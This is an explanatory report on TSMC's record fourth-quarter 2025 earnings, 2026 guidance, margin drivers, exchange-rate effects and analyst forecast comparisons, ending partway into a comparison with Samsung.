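# TSMC's record fourth-quarter 2025 earnings: results, 2026 guidance and market reaction

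## What TSMC sells and how it reports its results

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, is the world's largest contract chipmaker. Based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, it employs more than 90,000 people and makes processors for smartphones, PCs, cars and the data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI). Its shares trade in Taipei and New York. On 15 January 2026, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of 1,046.09 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$) and a record net profit of NT$505.74 billion for the last three months of 2025. The same day, it forecast revenue growth of close to 30% for 2026 and set a budget of US$52 billion to US$56 billion for factories and equipment. Investors study these figures closely, partly because many AI chip designers depend on TSMC to make their chips.

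### The foundry business

TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips that its customers design. It pioneered the pure form of this business in 1987. It sells no chips under its own name, so it never competes with its customers. Many of them are "fabless", meaning they own no chip factories, or fabs. TSMC's annual report for 2025 says the company made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year.

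*TSMC fourth-quarter revenue jumps 20%, beats forecasts* (Lee, 2026) names Nvidia and Apple among TSMC's customers. Nvidia designs AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and Apple designs the processors in its phones and computers. TSMC's managers often speak of their "customers' customers", by which they mainly mean the cloud service providers, which buy finished accelerators from firms such as Nvidia for their data centres.

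North American customers accounted for 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. TSMC assigns revenue mainly by the country where the customer has its headquarters, so a chip that Nvidia orders and a European data centre installs counts as North American revenue. TSMC puts its share of the industry at 40%, measured against what it calls "Foundry 2.0", a US$305 billion market that also includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that make their own chips, apart from memory. That share is not comparable with shares based on the older, narrower definition of a foundry.

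### Nodes and advanced packaging

TSMC produces wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a chip. A node is a generation of the manufacturing process. Each new node fits more transistors into the same area and lets them do the same work with less power. The numbers in node names (N7, N5, N3, N2) are in nanometres and once tracked a physical dimension of the transistor, but now they only label generations. Each label covers a family of processes, so N4, for example, belongs to the 5-nanometre family.

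TSMC calls its processes at 7 nanometres and below "advanced technologies". They made up 77% of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. N2 entered volume production that quarter, but the company's table of revenue by node did not yet list it.

TSMC reports each process node's share of wafer revenue, which excludes income from packaging, mask-making and other services. The 3-nanometre node accounted for 28% of wafer revenue, so multiplying 28% by the quarter's total revenue, which gives about NT$293 billion, overstates the node's revenue. The split by product type uses total revenue. Its largest category in 2025 was high-performance computing (HPC), at 58%. HPC includes PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations as well as AI accelerators, so its share is not a measure of AI sales.

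AI accelerators need the newest nodes because they perform enormous numbers of calculations at once, and electricity and heat limit how many a data centre can run. But a faster processor helps little if data reaches it slowly. The numbers that make up an AI model are stored in memory chips, and moving them across an ordinary circuit board takes time and energy. Advanced packaging shortens the distance. CoWoS, TSMC's best-known method, mounts the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring, so they work almost as one chip.

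An accelerator therefore passes through two kinds of factory, one for wafers (the "front end") and one for packaging and testing (the "back end"), and a shortage in either delays the finished product. On the October call with analysts, chief executive C.C. Wei described AI-related capacity at both ends as "very tight" (Refinitiv, *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025).

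### Gross, operating and net profit

TSMC reports profit at three levels, each after subtracting more costs than the one before. Suppose a small foundry sells wafers for $100:

| Line | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | 100% |
| Cost of making the wafers | −$40 | |
| **Gross profit** | **$60** | **60% (gross margin)** |
| Research, selling and administration | −$10 | |
| **Operating profit** | **$50** | **50% (operating margin)** |
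| Interest earned | +$2 | |
| Tax | −$8 | |
| **Net profit** | **$44** | **44% (net margin)** |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs. Operating margin also subtracts the cost of developing the next node and running the company. Net profit, the figure in most headlines, is what remains for shareholders, and it also depends on interest and tax. TSMC's gross, operating and net profit margins for the quarter were 62.3%, 54.0% and 48.3%.

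TSMC spreads the price of a new machine over several years as depreciation and records most of that depreciation as part of the cost of making wafers. Paying for the machine does not immediately reduce profit, so TSMC can spend heavily on factories and report record profits in the same quarter.

Profit and margin can also move in opposite directions. If the small foundry's revenue rises to $120 and its gross profit to $66, gross profit has grown by 10% but gross margin has fallen from 60% to 55%. On earnings calls, analysts would describe this drop of five percentage points as 500 basis points, since one basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

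### The reporting calendar

Taiwan requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the 10th of the following month. News about a TSMC quarter therefore arrives in pieces:

| Date | What TSMC published |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | Third-quarter results, with guidance for the fourth quarter |
| 10 November 2025 | October revenue |
| 10 December 2025 | November revenue |
| 9 January 2026 | December revenue and the total for the year |
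| 15 January 2026 | Fourth-quarter release, management report and analyst call |
| 16 January 2026 | Transcript of the call |
| February 2026 | Financial statements, with audited figures for the full year |

TSMC's monthly reports give little more than revenue in New Taiwan dollars and its change from earlier periods. The quarterly release adds profit, margins, the revenue shares of the main process nodes and guidance for the next quarter. The management report, *Operating Results Review*, gives sales by product type and region, a cost breakdown, cash flow, the number of wafers shipped and the average exchange rate.

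On the call, managers add explanations and sometimes give a number that is not in the release or the management report, such as Wei's forecast of close to 30% growth in 2026.

The audited statements are the final authority for any past figure, but only their full-year figures have been audited. The single-quarter columns in TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026) are labelled "unaudited". The full version, TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, mostly adds detail. For 2025, it lists NT$105.7 billion of interest income and NT$12.4 billion of finance costs separately, while the condensed version gives a single net figure of NT$93.4 billion.

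Transcripts are less reliable. In AllMind's uncorrected *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, chief financial officer Wendell Huang says advanced packaging was "close to 10%" of the previous year's revenue, then says "about 8%", and expects slightly over 10% in 2026. TSMC later corrected the official transcript, LSEG's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The corrected version gives the share as about 8% for 2024, slightly over 10% for 2025 and a low-teens percentage for 2026.

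Another correction changes the meaning of a forecast. In the raw version, Wei expects a significant increase in "CapEx" (capital expenditure) for 2028 and 2029, but the corrected version replaces "CapEx" with "capacity". The corrected version is a better guide to the business, though the raw one is closer to what investors heard on the day. Both still contain errors, such as an analyst's question about a capital budget of "TWD52 billion to TWD56 billion", which uses the code for New Taiwan dollars instead of US dollars and so makes the amount about thirty times too small.

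Chen and Hsiao's press report, *TSMC's 4Q25 revenue surges 20.5% on advanced process demand*, misstates the quarter's revenue as NT$1.4609 trillion, or US$46.21 billion. The correct figure is NT$1.04609 trillion. The report dropped a zero, and the error carried over into the dollar figure. Revenue a year earlier was NT$868.46 billion, so NT$1.4609 trillion would mean growth of 68%, not the 20.5% in the headline.

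### Two currencies and the October guidance

TSMC forecasts its revenue in US dollars, the currency in which most of its customers pay, but keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars. Each quarter therefore has two growth rates, and growth rates are comparable only in the same currency. In the fourth quarter, revenue rose 1.9% from the third quarter in US dollars and 5.7% in New Taiwan dollars. The New Taiwan dollar figure was higher because the average price of a US dollar rose from NT$29.91 to NT$31.01. Growth from the fourth quarter of 2024, when a US dollar cost NT$32.30, was higher in US dollars, at 25.5% compared with 20.5% in New Taiwan dollars.

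The guidance for the fourth quarter came with the third-quarter results on 16 October 2025. TSMC (2025) forecast:

- revenue between US$32.2 billion and US$33.4 billion;
- a gross margin between 59% and 61%;
- an operating margin between 49% and 51%.

TSMC based its two margin forecasts on an exchange rate of NT$30.6 per US dollar. The midpoint of its revenue range, US$32.8 billion, was 1% below third-quarter revenue and 22% above revenue a year earlier. The company did not forecast net profit. Multiplying the low ends of the revenue and operating margin ranges, then the high ends, gives an implied operating profit of roughly US$15.8 billion to US$17.0 billion. Estimating net profit also required estimates of interest and tax.

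TSMC's margin forecast includes an exchange rate because many of its costs are in New Taiwan dollars. When that currency weakens, each US dollar of sales converts into more of it, while wages and other local bills stay the same. On the October call, Huang said every 1% move in the rate changes gross margin by about 0.4 percentage points.

The choice of exchange rate can determine whether TSMC's revenue appears to fall within its forecast range. On 9 January, Lee converted the quarter's revenue to US$33.11 billion at that day's rate of NT$31.595 per US dollar and called it in line with the guidance. TSMC uses the quarter's average rate, NT$31.013, which gives US$33.73 billion, about 1% above the top of the range. At any rate above NT$31.32, the same revenue falls within the range. TSMC's method is the right one because the sales took place throughout the quarter.

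Translating the guidance into New Taiwan dollars at NT$30.6 to the US dollar is just as misleading. It puts the top of the range at NT$1,022 billion, which revenue appears to exceed by 2.4%, but more than half of that excess comes from the change in the exchange rate.

TSMC earned NT$19.50 per ordinary share, or about US$0.63. Each of its American depositary receipts (ADRs), which trade in New York, represents five ordinary shares, so earnings per ADR were US$3.14.

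### Revenue was public before the results

On 10 November, TSMC (2025) reported revenue of about NT$367.47 billion for October, and on 10 December, TSMC (2025) reported NT$343.61 billion for November. On 9 January, TSMC (2026) reported NT$335.00 billion for December and NT$3,809.05 billion for all of 2025.

Single months are a poor guide to the trend. October had the highest monthly revenue of 2025 but also the slowest year-over-year growth, at 16.9%. December's revenue was 2.5% lower than November's but 20.4% higher than a year earlier.

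Three months together are a different matter, because they are the quarter. TSMC's *2025 Monthly Revenue*, a table on the company's website, has the figures in millions of New Taiwan dollars:

367,473 + 343,614 + 335,003 = 1,046,090

That total matches, to the million, the revenue TSMC reported on 15 January. Lee added up the monthly figures on the day the December figure came out, six days before the results, and published a total of NT$1.046 trillion. Revenue was therefore already public, and the results added the news on costs, profit and the outlook for 2026.

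## Reading the accounts: why profit grew faster than revenue

In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue rose 20.5% from a year earlier and its net profit rose 35.0%. Most of the difference came from a wider operating margin, and a lower tax rate added about three percentage points to profit growth. Exchange-rate changes raised the results relative to the previous quarter but lowered them relative to a year earlier.

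### The income statement

The figures below come from TSMC's management report and are in billions of New Taiwan dollars, except for earnings per share.

| | 4Q25 | 3Q25 | 4Q24 | Full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,046.09 | 989.92 | 868.46 | 3,809.05 |
| Cost of revenue | −394.10 | −401.38 | −356.08 | −1,527.76 |
| **Gross profit** | **651.99** | **588.54** | **512.38** | **2,281.29** |
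| Operating expenses | −88.19 | −87.76 | −86.34 | −345.65 |
| Other operating items | +1.10 | −0.09 | −0.33 | +0.45 |
| **Operating profit** | **564.90** | **500.69** | **425.71** | **1,936.09** |
| Non-operating items | +27.46 | +24.68 | +23.09 | +105.57 |
| Tax | −86.94 | −73.61 | −74.33 | −326.26 |
| **Net profit** | **505.74** | **452.30** | **374.68** | **1,717.88** |
| Earnings per share (NT$) | 19.50 | 17.44 | 14.45 | 66.25 |

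Operating expenses in the fourth quarter consisted of NT$64.9 billion for research and development and NT$23.3 billion for selling, general and administrative costs. Nearly all of the non-operating gain was interest earned on TSMC's cash, less interest paid on its debts. The net profit line covers only TSMC's own shareholders. Outside investors own parts of some subsidiaries and bore NT$0.33 billion of losses in the quarter, so net profit is slightly higher than the total calculated from the lines above it. The number of shares hardly changed over the year, so earnings per share also rose by 35.0%.

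The table in the PDF of TSMC's 15 January release misstates operating profit for the fourth quarter of 2024 as NT$452,713 million. The correct figure, from TSMC's condensed statements, is NT$425,713 million, so someone swapped two digits. Two other figures in the release confirm the error. Operating profit growth is listed as 32.7%, which fits 425,713, whereas 452,713 would give 24.8%. Profit before tax is listed as NT$448,798 million, and a company with a non-operating gain cannot earn less before tax than it earned from operations.

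The mistake matters because it puts the year-earlier operating margin at 52.1% instead of 49.0%. That hides most of the margin improvement, which is the main reason profit grew faster than revenue.

### Growth in two currencies

TSMC's revenue grew faster in New Taiwan dollars than in US dollars from the third quarter, but more slowly from a year earlier. Converting the fourth quarter's US$33.73 billion at the earlier period's exchange rate separates the growth of the business from the effect of the currency:

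| Change in 4Q25 revenue (NT$ billion) | From 3Q25 | From 4Q24 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the earlier exchange rate | +19.0 | +221.0 |
| Effect of the exchange rate | +37.2 | −43.4 |
| **Reported change** | **+56.2** | **+177.6** |

Exchange-rate changes accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in New Taiwan dollar revenue from the third quarter. Over the year, they reduced growth by about a fifth.

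Profit growth also depends on the currency used. Earnings per ADR, which TSMC states in US dollars, rose about 40% over the year, from US$2.24 to US$3.14. From the third quarter they rose about 7.5%, compared with 11.8% for earnings per ordinary share in New Taiwan dollars. Comparing the 35.0% rise in net profit, measured in New Taiwan dollars, with the 25.5% rise in US-dollar revenue therefore understates how much faster profit grew.

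### From 20.5% more revenue to 35.0% more profit

If every cost had grown at the same rate as revenue, operating profit would also have risen by 20.5%. Instead, it rose by NT$139.2 billion, or 32.7%, and the increase splits into two parts.

A year earlier, TSMC kept 49.0% of its revenue as operating profit. At that margin, the additional NT$177.6 billion of revenue would have produced another NT$87.1 billion. But the margin also widened by 5.0 percentage points, to 54.0%, and 5.0% of the new, larger revenue is NT$52.1 billion. The same method can be carried down to net profit:

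| Source of the change from 4Q24 to 4Q25 | NT$ billion |
|---|---|
| More revenue, at the old operating margin | +87.1 |
| Wider operating margin | +52.1 |
| Higher non-operating gain | +4.4 |
| Tax on the extra profit, at the old tax rate | −23.8 |
| Lower tax rate | +11.2 |
| Larger share of losses borne by outside investors | +0.1 |
| **Increase in net profit** | **+131.1** |

How much of the rise in operating profit came from higher revenue and how much from the wider margin depends partly on the order of the calculation. Valuing the extra revenue at the new margin attributes NT$95.9 billion of the rise to revenue and NT$43.3 billion to the margin. The wider margin therefore accounts for between 31% and 37% of the rise, depending on the order.

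A higher gross margin accounted for NT$34.8 billion, or two-thirds, of the operating margin's contribution to profit growth. Most of the rest, NT$15.8 billion, came from operating expenses, which rose only 2.1% and so fell from 10.0% of revenue to 8.4%. TSMC calls this "operating leverage". Some costs stay much the same when sales grow, so they take up a smaller share of revenue.

That explanation fits research spending, which rose 13.3%, more slowly than revenue. It fits selling, general and administrative costs less well, because they fell by a fifth, from NT$29.1 billion to NT$23.3 billion. That drop accounted for about three-quarters of the gain from operating expenses. The earlier figure was well above the quarterly averages of about NT$24 billion in 2024 and NT$25 billion in 2025, so part of the improvement reflects a high starting point and is unlikely to recur every year.

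#### The lower tax rate

TSMC's effective tax rate fell to 14.7% of profit before tax, from 16.6% a year earlier. At the old rate, its tax bill would have been NT$11.2 billion higher and net profit would have grown by 32.0% instead of 35.0%.

TSMC had forecast the low tax rate. The transcript *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* records its forecast of about 20% for the second quarter, when it expected to set aside tax on undistributed earnings, and 14% to 15% for the third and fourth quarters. Because the rate varies between quarters, one quarter's rate is a poor guide to the full year's, which was 16.0%. Taiwan's standard rate is 20%, and in its audited accounts TSMC attributes much of the difference to NT$62.3 billion of tax credits.

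On the January call, Huang forecast a tax rate of 17% to 18% for 2026, according to LSEG's transcript. At 17.5%, the fourth quarter's net profit would have been about 3% lower. The tax rate helped profit grow faster than revenue this quarter, but it was therefore likely to slow profit growth relative to revenue in 2026.

#### The previous quarter and the full year

Operating profit rose by NT$64.2 billion from the third quarter, more because of the wider margin than because of higher revenue. The wider margin added NT$35.8 billion, and the additional revenue, at the old margin, added NT$28.4 billion. The tax rate rose from 14.0% to 14.7%, which limited the growth in net profit.

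Over the full year, revenue grew 31.6% in New Taiwan dollars, while operating profit and net profit each grew 46.4%. About two-thirds of the rise in operating profit came from additional revenue at the 2024 margin, and the rest came from a higher margin. Fourth-quarter profit growth followed the same pattern.

### Why gross margin rose to 62.3%

Gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter to 62.3% in the fourth. TSMC attributed the increase to cost improvement, a favourable exchange rate and higher capacity utilisation, listed in that order. It did not say how much each contributed.

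The reasons come from a standard list. In the transcript of the July 2025 call, TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Huang named six factors that determine the company's profitability:

| Factor | What happened in 4Q25 |
|---|---|
| Development and ramp-up of leading technology | N2 entered volume production |
| Pricing | TSMC gave no figure |
| Capacity utilisation | Rose from the third quarter, by an unstated amount |
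| Cost reduction | The first cause TSMC named |
| Technology mix | 3-nanometre chips rose from 23% to 28% of wafer revenue |
| Exchange rate | The average US dollar rose from NT$29.91 to NT$31.01 |

#### How much was currency

The exchange rate is the only one of the six factors that an outsider can estimate with any confidence. Nearly all of TSMC's revenue is in US dollars, while about 75% of its manufacturing costs are in New Taiwan dollars. Because of this mismatch, Huang's rule of thumb is that each 1% move in the exchange rate changes gross margin by 0.4 percentage points.

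Applying the rule to the quarter gives:

| 4Q25 gross margin compared with | Change in the US dollar's average price | Change in margin (points) | Due to currency | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q25 | +3.7% | +2.8 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Midpoint of the October guidance | +1.3% | +2.3 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| 4Q24 | −4.0% | +3.3 | −1.6 | +4.9 |

Currency thus explains about half of the improvement from the third quarter, though that may be a slight overestimate. If a quarter of manufacturing costs are in foreign currencies, those costs also rise when the New Taiwan dollar weakens. Starting from the third quarter's margin, each 1% fall in the currency would then add about 0.3 points. Currency would therefore have added about 1.1 points instead of 1.5, or two-fifths of the quarterly gain.

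The exchange rate, however, explains only a small part of why the margin exceeded guidance. The US dollar averaged only 1.3% above the rate TSMC had assumed in October, which added about half a point to the margin, or roughly a quarter of the 2.3 points by which it exceeded the midpoint. Without that, the margin would have been about 61.8%, still above the 61% at the top of the range. On the January call, Huang also said the margin exceeded the range mainly because costs improved more than expected, with the exchange rate a secondary factor.

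The two answers differ because TSMC had already built most of the currency gain into its forecast. In October, according to Refinitiv's transcript, Huang expected the exchange rate to lift the margin, with the cost of running new overseas factories offsetting part of the gain. The assumed move from NT$29.91 to NT$30.6 was worth about 0.9 points by the rule of thumb, yet TSMC forecast a rise of only 0.5 points at the midpoint. It was in effect expecting factors other than currency to lower the margin by about 0.4 points. The surprise in the gross margin was that those factors instead raised it by about 1.3 points.

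In the third quarter, gross margin exceeded the top of TSMC's guidance range by 2.0 percentage points, but Huang attributed most of the excess to the exchange rate. The fourth quarter's smaller excess of 1.3 points is better evidence of an improvement in the factories.

TSMC's operating margin beat its guidance by more than its gross margin did. Operating margin was 54.0%, 4.0 points above the midpoint of the forecast range. The higher gross margin accounted for 2.3 of those points. The other 1.7 came from operating expenses, which were a little over 8% of revenue, compared with the 10% implied by the midpoints of the gross and operating margin forecasts.

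#### Costs, utilisation and mix

Higher utilisation raises the margin because much of a chip factory's cost is fixed. Depreciation alone made up about 42% of TSMC's cost of revenue in 2025. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $40 million a quarter, spends $1,000 on materials for each wafer and sells wafers for $12,000. At 10,000 wafers a quarter, each one costs $5,000 to make and the gross margin is 58.3%. At 11,000 wafers, the cost falls to $4,636 and the margin rises to 61.4%.

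"Cost improvement" is vaguer and overlaps with utilisation. On the January call, managers mentioned getting more wafers out of existing factories, converting 5-nanometre production lines to 3-nanometre work and negotiating with suppliers. Wei said that a productivity gain of 1% or 2% "is free to TSMC". Speeding up machines and leaving fewer of them idle both spread fixed costs over more wafers, so even a detailed breakdown from TSMC would involve some judgement to separate the two.

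Wafer shipments are a poor guide to utilisation. They fell 3.0% from the third quarter, although TSMC reported that its factories were busier. Utilisation measures how much of the factories' capacity is in use, and a 3-nanometre wafer needs more processing than one made with older technology, so factories can be busier while finishing fewer wafers.

The average cost of making a wafer rose by about 1%, because cost of revenue fell 1.8% while shipments fell by more. Revenue per wafer rose 9% in New Taiwan dollars and 5% in US dollars. The factories may still have made large savings, because the growing share of expensive 3-nanometre wafers would otherwise have pushed the average cost up further.

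The shift towards 3-nanometre (N3) chips probably lowered the gross margin. Huang said in January that the gross margin on N3 would reach the company's average sometime in 2026, which means it was still below average in the fourth quarter. More N3 sales raise revenue per wafer and can raise total profit while reducing the percentage margin. TSMC did not list technology mix among the causes of the quarter's margin improvement.

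Gross margin continued to rise, reaching 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) again attributes the increase to cost improvement and utilisation. The margin fell in the third quarter as shipments of 2-nanometre chips increased, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

### Wafer prices and revenue per wafer

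A company with full factories could also widen its margin by raising prices. On the January call, Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% in 2025, for the second year in a row. He attributed this to a larger share of leading-edge chips and to price increases, and asked whether 20% a year was the new normal.

Huang did not dispute the estimate. He agreed that the average price rises with every new node, but said that in the last few years the benefit from pricing "was just enough to cover the inflation cost" of tools, equipment, materials and labour. He attributed the higher profitability to utilisation, productivity and flexible use of factories across nodes. He did not answer Simpson's question about whether the first-quarter forecast included price increases.

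TSMC does not publish its prices. The nearest public substitute is revenue divided by the number of wafers shipped, counted as 12-inch wafers so that smaller ones do not distort the total:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped (million) | 12.91 | 15.02 | +16.4% |
| Total revenue per wafer (US$) | 6,980 | 8,150 | +16.8% |
| Wafer revenue per wafer (US$) | 6,060 | 7,000 | +15.5% |
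| Total revenue per wafer (NT$) | 224,200 | 253,600 | +13.1% |
| Cost of revenue per wafer (NT$) | 98,400 | 101,700 | +3.4% |

The 16.8% rise is close to Simpson's 20%, but it is not an ordinary price increase. Total revenue includes packaging and other services, which grew 41% in 2025 without adding to the wafer count. Using only the wafer revenue in the audited accounts lowers the increase to 15.5%.

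Product mix is a bigger problem. A foundry might sell old wafers for $4,000 and new ones for $16,000. If new wafers go from 20% to 25% of its shipments, its average price rises 9%, from $6,400 to $7,000, even though no customer pays more for the same product. TSMC's sales shifted toward newer wafers in 2025. Revenue from 3-nanometre wafers grew 73% and revenue from 5-nanometre wafers grew 37%, while combined revenue from nodes older than 7 nanometres grew 8%. The 3- and 5-nanometre nodes together supplied 86% of the year's increase in wafer revenue.

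The fourth quarter helps to show how much mix matters, because the year-on-year change in mix was smaller than for the full year. The 3-nanometre share of wafer revenue rose two percentage points, compared with six for the full year. Total revenue per wafer rose 8.3%, from US$7,860 to about US$8,520, which was half the full-year rate. That 8.3% includes packaging and some change in mix, which suggests that customers paid much less than 20% more for the same wafer. TSMC shipped 15.9% more wafers than a year earlier, so volume contributed more to the quarter's growth than price or mix did.

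Huang's claim about inflation is harder to test. Revenue per wafer rose by about NT$29,400 in 2025, while cost per wafer rose by only about NT$3,300. This gap may overstate how far TSMC's price increases outpaced inflation in its costs, because lower depreciation offset much of the rise in other costs. Depreciation per wafer fell 11%, as TSMC spread the cost of its machines over more output. All other manufacturing costs per wafer rose 17%, or about NT$8,700. They include the cost of factory staff, which grew 44% in total, partly because profit-sharing bonuses rise with profit.

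TSMC would have needed to raise its prices by about 4% of 2024 revenue per wafer to cover that NT$8,700. An increase of that size fits the fourth-quarter figures, and product mix and packaging could plausibly account for much of the remaining increase in revenue per wafer. The estimate is rough because newer wafers need more materials and processing even if input prices stay the same, and rising machine prices reach the accounts only gradually, through depreciation.

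Huang's explanation is therefore believable, but the accounts cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require prices and costs for the same product in both years, and TSMC publishes neither. TSMC also had a commercial reason to play down its pricing power because, as Simpson noted, it usually negotiates prices with customers around that time of year. In June 2026, Huang did not rule out price increases in an interview with the BBC, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社 CNA) in *台積電財務長接受BBC專訪 未排除產品漲價可能* (2026).

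## Measuring the profit against forecasts and against Samsung's

TSMC's net profit of NT$505.74 billion was 5.7% to 8.6% above the main analyst forecasts, depending on which data company compiled them. Nearly all the surprise came from margins, because revenue was already public. TSMC earned about 30% more operating profit than Samsung Electronics, on about half the revenue. SK hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, had a higher operating margin than either company.

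### Three forecasts of the same profit

Several data companies publish an average, or consensus, of analysts' forecasts. Their averages differ because they use different groups of analysts and different methods. The Manila Times' *Taiwan's TSMC logs net profit jump on AI boom* (2026) compares the result with a Bloomberg survey. Qin's *TSMC Ends 2025 With a Bang as AI Keeps Boosting Profits* (2026) uses a FactSet consensus. *TSMC Q4 profit jumps 35% to record, beats expectations* (Lee, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses a "SmartEstimate" from LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group.

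| Forecast | Expected net profit (NT$ billion) | Actual profit above forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LSEG SmartEstimate | 478.4 | 5.7% |
| Bloomberg survey | 466.69 | 8.4% |
| FactSet consensus | 465.83 | 8.6% |

The investment research firm Zacks reported a larger beat of 11.4%, measured on earnings per ADR in US dollars. The size of the beat also depends on the date of the forecast. On 12 January, the SmartEstimate was NT$475.2 billion, based on 19 analysts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TSMC Q4 profit poised to soar 27% as AI demand drives growth* (2026). By 15 January it had risen to NT$478.4 billion, based on 20 analysts, which reduced the eventual beat from 6.4% to 5.7%.

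#### How a SmartEstimate works

A simple consensus gives every analyst the same weight. A SmartEstimate gives more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts who have been accurate in the past. *Benefiting from the SmartEstimate during times of uncertainty* (Dhillon, 2020) describes how LSEG calculates it. LSEG first removes forecasts more than 120 days old. If most analysts revise their forecasts within a short period, it also removes the unrevised ones, on the assumption that these predate important news. It then rates the remaining analysts from one to five stars for accuracy and calculates a weighted average. According to LSEG's *StarMine quantitative analytics*, the weights also depend on the date of each forecast.

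Suppose three analysts forecast profits of $90, $100 and $110. The simple average is $100. If the $90 forecast is five months old, LSEG drops it. If the analyst who forecast $110 then counts twice as much as the other, the weighted average is about $107. (LSEG's actual weights are more complicated.)

LSEG predicts surprises using the gap between its SmartEstimate and the simple average of the same analysts' forecasts. Its research found that when the gap is more than 2%, the SmartEstimate correctly predicts the direction of the surprise about 70% of the time. TSMC's SmartEstimate was 2.7% above the FactSet consensus and 2.5% above Bloomberg's. Those averages come from other groups of analysts, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the more accurate forecasters expected TSMC to beat the consensus.

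The SmartEstimate is therefore probably the fairest of the three benchmarks for this quarter, and the 5.7% by which profit exceeded it is probably the best single measure of the surprise. It was also the closest to the actual profit, but one quarter is weak evidence for the method, which LSEG sells.

### The surprise was in the margins

Investors had known TSMC's revenue since 9 January. It was only 1.0%, or about NT$10.2 billion, above the SmartEstimate of NT$1,035.9 billion cited in The Standard's *TSMC posts Q4 revenue of T104608 billion above forecasts*.

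Analysts had six days to add that revenue to their profit forecasts. Even if none of them did and TSMC had earned the extra revenue at no cost, it would account for only about NT$8.7 billion of profit after tax, less than a third of the NT$27.3 billion by which profit exceeded the SmartEstimate.

A profit forecast can also be turned into a rough forecast of the operating margin. For the SmartEstimate of NT$478.4 billion, the steps are:

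1. Add back tax at 14.5%, the midpoint of TSMC's own forecast for the quarter. This gives a profit before tax of NT$559.5 billion.
2. Subtract a non-operating gain of NT$24.7 billion, the same as in the third quarter. This leaves an operating profit of NT$534.8 billion.
3. Divide by the known revenue of NT$1,046.1 billion. The result is an operating margin of 51.1%.

The same steps work for the other two forecasts:

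| | Operating margin |
|---|---|
| TSMC's October guidance | 49% to 51% |
| Implied by the FactSet consensus | 49.7% |
| Implied by the Bloomberg survey | 49.8% |
| Implied by the SmartEstimate | 51.1% |
| **Actual** | **54.0%** |

Using 14% or 15% for the tax rate changes these estimates by only about 0.3 percentage points. The difference between 51.1% and 54.0% added about NT$25.7 billion after tax, nearly all of the NT$27.3 billion surprise.

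The Bloomberg and FactSet averages were thus close to the figure implied by the midpoint of TSMC's guidance, and the SmartEstimate was close to the top of the range. Analysts had largely accepted the company's margin forecast, which TSMC then beat, mainly because its costs improved more than it had expected. Zacks' figures show the same pattern, with revenue 1.4% above its consensus and earnings per ADR 11.4% above.

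### What "record" means

TSMC's fourth-quarter net profit was the highest it had reported for any quarter in New Taiwan dollars. The previous record, set three months earlier, was NT$452.30 billion. In US dollars, at each quarter's average exchange rate, profit rose from about US$15.1 billion to US$16.3 billion.

A record was widely expected, since all three forecasts were above the previous high of NT$452.30 billion. Profit could have fallen 5% short of the SmartEstimate and still set a record. Because TSMC is growing so quickly, the amount by which profit beat the forecasts is more informative than the record.

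Press reports also counted how long TSMC's profit had been growing, and their counts appear to disagree. BNN Bloomberg said a record would mark the eighth consecutive quarter of profit growth, while Reuters' *TSMC fourth-quarter profit leaps to record driven by AI boom* (2026) described the result as the seventh straight quarter of double-digit growth. Both counts compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and both are correct:

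| Count | First quarter of the run | Length by 4Q25 |
|---|---|---|
| Any growth from a year earlier | 1Q24 | 8 quarters |
| Growth of at least 10% from a year earlier | 2Q24 | 7 quarters |
| New quarterly record | 2Q25 | 3 quarters |

Profit in the first quarter of 2024 grew by less than 10%, so it counts only towards the longer run. TSMC reported a 19.3% fall in net profit for the fourth quarter of 2023, which broke the previous pattern. The run of records is shorter because each record has to exceed the profit of every earlier quarter.

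#### Later records

TSMC's net profit set a new record in each of the next three quarters. It reached NT$763.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 68.7% from NT$452.30 billion a year earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). That was the sixth record quarter in a row and the eleventh consecutive quarter of year-on-year growth (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Profit rose 8.0% from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter profit of about NT$707 billion.

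That 8.0% understates how much the business grew. According to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, TSMC's second-quarter profit included a one-off gain on shares it held in another company. TSMC's non-operating gain then fell from NT$95.8 billion to NT$34.6 billion. Operating profit, which excludes such gains, rose by about 14%.

The surprise was smaller in that quarter, but its size still depended on the benchmark. Profit was 2.2% above the LSEG forecast of NT$746.3 billion that 박 cited and 3.2% above the average of NT$739.5 billion that 张 used.

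### TSMC and Samsung

Samsung is TSMC's rival in contract chipmaking, but it also makes memory chips, phones, televisions and home appliances. It published preliminary figures on 8 January and full results on 29 January. The Korea Times' *Samsung reports solid recovery in 2025* puts Samsung's fourth-quarter operating profit at 20.1 trillion won (US$14.03 billion), a company record.

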